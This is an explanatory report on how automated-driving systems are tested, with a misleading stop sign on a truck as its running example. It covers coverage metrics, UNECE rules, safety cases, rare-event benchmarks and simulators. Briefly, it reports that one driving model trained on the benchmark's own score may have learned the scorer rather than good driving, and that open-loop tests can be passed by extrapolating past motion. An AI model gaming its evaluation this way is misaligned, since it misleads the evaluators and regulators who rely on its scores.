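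ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as when a car stops for a billboard because its software misinterprets what the sensors detect. Developers using the standard sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They can write tests only for the known scenarios. They have to search for the unknown ones in simulation or on the road, and the mileage calculations apply to road testing.

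### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of a list of situations that the tests have included, so a coverage figure means little without the list. Suppose a tester describes scenes by five factors: the type of sign or signal, what it is attached to, the type of road, the traffic, and the weather and light. If each factor has five values, there are 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations.

The tester could include each value at least once, which takes only five tests. Including every pair of values takes at least 25 tests. A stop sign on a truck on a freeway is a combination of three values. The table shows how likely each list of tests is to contain that combination if the tester makes the list as short as possible and otherwise combines values at random.

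| What appears at least once | Fewest tests | Chance of including a stop sign on a truck on a freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 5 | 4% |
| Every pair of values | 25 | 20% |
| Every set of three values | 125 | 100% |
| Every full combination | 3,125 | 100% |

A manufacturer could truthfully report 100% coverage of any of these lists. The shortest one would include a stop sign, a truck carrying something and a freeway, but most likely in three separate tests. Even the longest list would miss a truck carrying a stop sign if nobody had included "truck" as a possible location for a sign. Collections of misleading scenes, like the one Adejumo and colleagues built for their monitor, could help testers add such missing values.

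The European Commission's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) partly addresses this. Under the guidance, coverage can refer to the operating environment, the car's driving skills, the type of scenario, the rules of the road, and the ways these depend on one another. A footnote states that no single item is enough. That is the right principle for a stop sign, whose meaning depends on the road. But a manufacturer that checks only pairs of items would still have a good chance of missing the truck.

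Some sources also support testing on a short list of scenarios. The French government's transport directorate (DGITM, 2025) describes a European plan for about ten "essential" scenarios that every system would have to pass. It presents this list as a complement to covering as many foreseeable situations as possible. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* compares experts' selection of scenarios to the choice of situations in a human driving test.

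A short driving test works for people because an examiner can reasonably assume that a candidate who stops correctly at one junction knows what a stop sign is for. That assumption is unsafe for a trained network, because a network that stops for every visible stop sign would also pass.

### What the United Nations adopted in 2026

On June 24, 2026, a vehicle-standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

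The rules, known as Regulation No. 185, are not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object to the draft. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, falls under a separate 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member country decides whether to bring such a text into its own law, so the UN vote does not by itself change what Waymo must do in Texas or California. The accompanying guidance was still in draft in late 2026. The version under discussion, UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), is due for a vote in March 2027.

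The rules contain relatively few fixed tests. According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on how the manufacturer manages safety, its safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), and monitoring of the cars in service.

Regulators have a good reason to use safety cases instead of a fixed set of published tests, because manufacturers could train their systems to pass those tests without improving much elsewhere. A safety case can also cover a city or a type of vehicle that no standard test fits. Its weakness is that it starts from the manufacturer's own view of what might go wrong. Uber's test cars had passed people crossing outside crosswalks before the crash in Tempe, but the software's design still did not account for them.

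Independent assessors can run their own tests to check the argument. Under a proposal in the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), these tests depend on the system's features, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. If a manufacturer claims that its car obeys stop signs, an assessor will naturally check that the car stops, but would have no reason from that claim to test a sign that does not apply.

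The regulation also lists things that road users do. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions a table that covers the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Such a table is useful for testing cases like a deer running into the road. But a tester who worked from behaviours alone would probably overlook a stop sign on a truck, because only the sign's position makes it misleading.

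Monitoring in service could catch a needless stop that both the manufacturer and the assessor had missed, but only after a car has braked on a real freeway. Its usefulness also depends on whether the company records needless stops that cause no collision.

### Benchmarks of unfamiliar scenes

Researchers have built their own tests of unfamiliar situations, and their idea of "unfamiliar" has changed. CARNOVEL, a 2020 benchmark run in the CARLA simulator, tested driving models on scenes that differed from their training, such as roundabouts, hills and unusual turns. It measured how models handled distribution shift in road shape and traffic, for example whether a model trained on flat streets could drive up a hill. It did not test whether a model would respond to a sign only when the sign applied.

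Later benchmarks tested models on unusual objects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, wrote questions about 9,768 real road scenes. Each scene had a "corner case", which they defined as an object from an unusual category or an unusual example of a common one. A second language model graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best general model at the time, scored 63 out of 100 for driving advice and 49 for describing marked traffic signs and how they affect driving.

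These scores are now of historical interest, but the definition still matters. A stop sign on a truck would not count as a corner case under either part of the definition, because the sign is a common object and can look exactly like any other stop sign.

### Searching 6.4 million miles for rare events

Waymo's dataset of rare events is much closer to what a robotaxi encounters. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the company searched 6.4 million miles of its driving logs using hand-written criteria and language models. The search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those, or about 2,000 miles (0.03% of the total).

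The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras. Waymo released 2,037 segments for training and 479 for validation, and held back the last part of the other 1,505 for testing. The models therefore train on some of the same kinds of event that appear in the test. As a result, the dataset tests how they handle rare situations more than entirely new ones, although some cities appear only in the test segments.

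The researchers sorted the segments into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists, debris, special vehicles and cars that cut in. None is for signs that do not apply. One group came from searching for unusual objects with Google's Gemini, so it may include a truck with a stop sign. But most of the search criteria describe events that forced a driver to react. If a human driver sees a stop sign on a truck and correctly carries on, the car moves just as it would in ordinary driving.

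The labelling has the same tendency. Labellers choose a critical moment in each segment and are told to pick a frame in which the car has already started to act. There is no such frame when the right response is to do nothing. Using these frames also lets a model continue what the car has already begun, a shortcut that was also possible in Luo and colleagues' stop-sign tests.

### How many points a needless stop loses

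Xu and colleagues score a model's plan by comparing it with three possible paths that human raters have marked out of 10. Raters deduct two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point each for unnecessary braking and inefficiency. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

A plan that stays close to a rated path gets that path's mark, *s*. A plan that strays further gets

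*s* × 0.1^max(*r* − 1, 0),

where *r* is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. At speeds above 11 m/s, the allowed distance along the road is 4 metres after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. Sideways, it is 1 metre and 1.8 metres. The scorer uses whichever direction gives the larger *r*, takes the best match among the three paths at each time, and averages the results. No plan gets less than 4.

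Suppose a car at 65 mph comes up behind a truck carrying a stop sign, and the model plans to brake gently at 2 m/s². After three seconds the car would be 9 metres behind where it would have been at a steady 65 mph, and after five seconds it would be 25 metres behind. If all three rated paths continue at normal speed, the plan gets the minimum score of 4.

But the raters deliberately choose paths that differ, so one of the three may well brake for the sign. If they deduct one point for unnecessary braking, the model's plan gets 9 out of 10. If they also deduct one point for inefficiency and two for safety, it gets 6. The same mistake can score from 4 to 9, depending on which paths the raters had to choose from and how they judged the risk of being hit from behind.

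The best score Xu and colleagues list is 7.986, for a model called Poutine. Other models they describe score between 7.54 and 7.78. A model that braked for the truck could score higher on that scene than Poutine's average. The scores are useful for comparing models across many rare events, but an average hides this kind of error.

Poutine also had an advantage in training because its developers used the benchmark's own score as the reward. AutoVLA's developers, whose system scored 7.556, rewarded closeness to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues think this difference explains much of Poutine's larger improvement. Poutine may have learned to drive more as the raters prefer, or it may have learned details of the scoring, and more tests of the same kind cannot show which.

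### Pairs of scenes that look alike

Another benchmark, *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests models with questions about still images. People wrote and checked its 6,650 questions, which progress from objects to whole scenes to decisions. Most models did worst at identifying special features of a scene that should affect driving, such as roadworks or an accident. GPT-4.1 scored highest on this task with 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

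The researchers also collected 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes and asked for the best action in each. If a model answers 60% of such questions correctly and its errors are independent, it should get both scenes in a pair right 36% of the time. Almost every model got fewer pairs right than this calculation predicted from its accuracy. This would happen if models responded to the general look of a scene, because a model that gives the same answer to two similar scenes requiring different actions can get at most one of them right. Such a model could score 50% without getting any pair right.

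With only 60 pairs, the shortfall was statistically clear for just a few models, such as Llama with 11 billion parameters. But the method would suit the stop sign well. A tester could make two versions of the same freeway photograph, one with the sign on the truck and one with a road worker holding it up at a closure. A model that can distinguish the two cases would get both right. Like the other question-and-answer tests, this would measure how well the model can interpret the scene but not how a car would respond.

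### When the model does the driving

All of these recent benchmarks are open-loop, so the model's mistakes don't affect what happens next. According to Xu and colleagues, studies of the nuScenes recordings found that a model could do well by extending the car's past movement, without using the cameras. Such a model would score perfectly on passing the truck but also drive through every real stop sign.

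Tests on recorded drives and tests in closed-loop simulation can rank models differently. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a nine-billion-parameter driving model. On recorded drives, its predicted paths were closer to the human driver's than those of any other model tested. In a closed-loop simulator called AlpaSim, a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, made more progress and had a higher overall score, but the Xiaomi model had fewer close encounters and left the road less often. The Xiaomi model may drive more cautiously, which its error on recorded paths did not show. In Luo and colleagues' pedestrian task, AutoVLA improved on one kind of test and got worse on the other after training.

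Unlike recordings, a closed-loop test of the stop sign on the truck would show whether the car brakes, how hard, and whether it speeds up again. If the truck stays ahead, a car that slows for the sign falls back until it can no longer detect the sign, then speeds up and detects it again. An open-loop test would never show this cycle because it always puts the car back on the human driver's path.

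### Generated scenes and world models

Closed-loop tests need a simulator, which can also generate rare scenes. Some simulators now use a world model, a trained network that predicts how a scene will change after the car acts. Developers can start from one recorded drive and produce many variations, including ones too dangerous to stage. They can then use these variations to test a driving model or train it.

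The predictions have to be realistic for either purpose. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, tested this with TrafficBots V1.5, a model that simulates traffic from above. They ran 4,393 recorded scenes twice. In one run the model controlled every vehicle, and in the other the car under test repeated its recorded path while the model controlled the rest. Because the recorded path was real, the surrounding traffic should have been at least as realistic in the second run as in the first.

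Realism fell noticeably in the second run in 25% to 30% of the scenes, depending on the threshold. In one example, the test car stopped at a junction when the light turned yellow, as its human driver had done. The simulated vehicle behind did not react and drove into it. Schofield and colleagues point out that a driving model trained in this simulator to avoid collisions would learn not to stop at junctions.

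The vehicles that mattered most to the test car were disturbed the most. Their realism scores changed by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.025 for the vehicles the standard benchmark evaluates. To reduce the problem, the researchers propose training the simulator with some vehicles following their recorded paths, so that it learns to respond to traffic it does not control.

This weakness affects tests of how a model responds to a stop sign that does not apply. The main danger of a needless stop on a freeway is being hit from behind, so the test result depends on how the following vehicle reacts. A model trained among simulated drivers who never brake in time will learn to avoid stopping even for real hazards, while a needless stop will look harmless if those drivers always brake perfectly.

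There is little evidence so far that gains from generated scenes carry over to real roads. Luo and colleagues' van responded better to a dummy pedestrian after training on rebuilt scenes, but only in a handful of runs in an empty car park. Xiaomi ran its model in a real vehicle, but those tests showed only that the model could run fast enough. Better results in a simulator are a reason to try a model on the road under supervision, but they don't replace the road test, because a simulator can contain the same mistaken assumptions as the training scenes it produced.

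### A test for one stop sign

A test of the stop sign on the truck would not be hard to design. The car would follow the truck along a simulated freeway, once with the sign and once without it. The car would fail if it braked harder than 2 m/s² only when the sign was there. The tester would add scenes in which a road worker holds up the same sign at a closure, so that a car could not pass by ignoring every stop sign on a freeway.

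If the car drives past the truck correctly in 300 independent runs, its true failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the situation occurs. At one encounter per million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet about 104 such trucks a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean about one needless stop a year. A fleet ten times as large would need a failure rate below 0.1% for the same result, and demonstrating that would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

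Three hundred runs with small variations on one truck and one stretch of road would provide little more evidence than a few runs, so the tester would need many different trucks, signs, roads and lighting conditions. Some runs should use a real truck on a track, because a rendered sign may lack the glare, dirt and reflections that a real camera would record.
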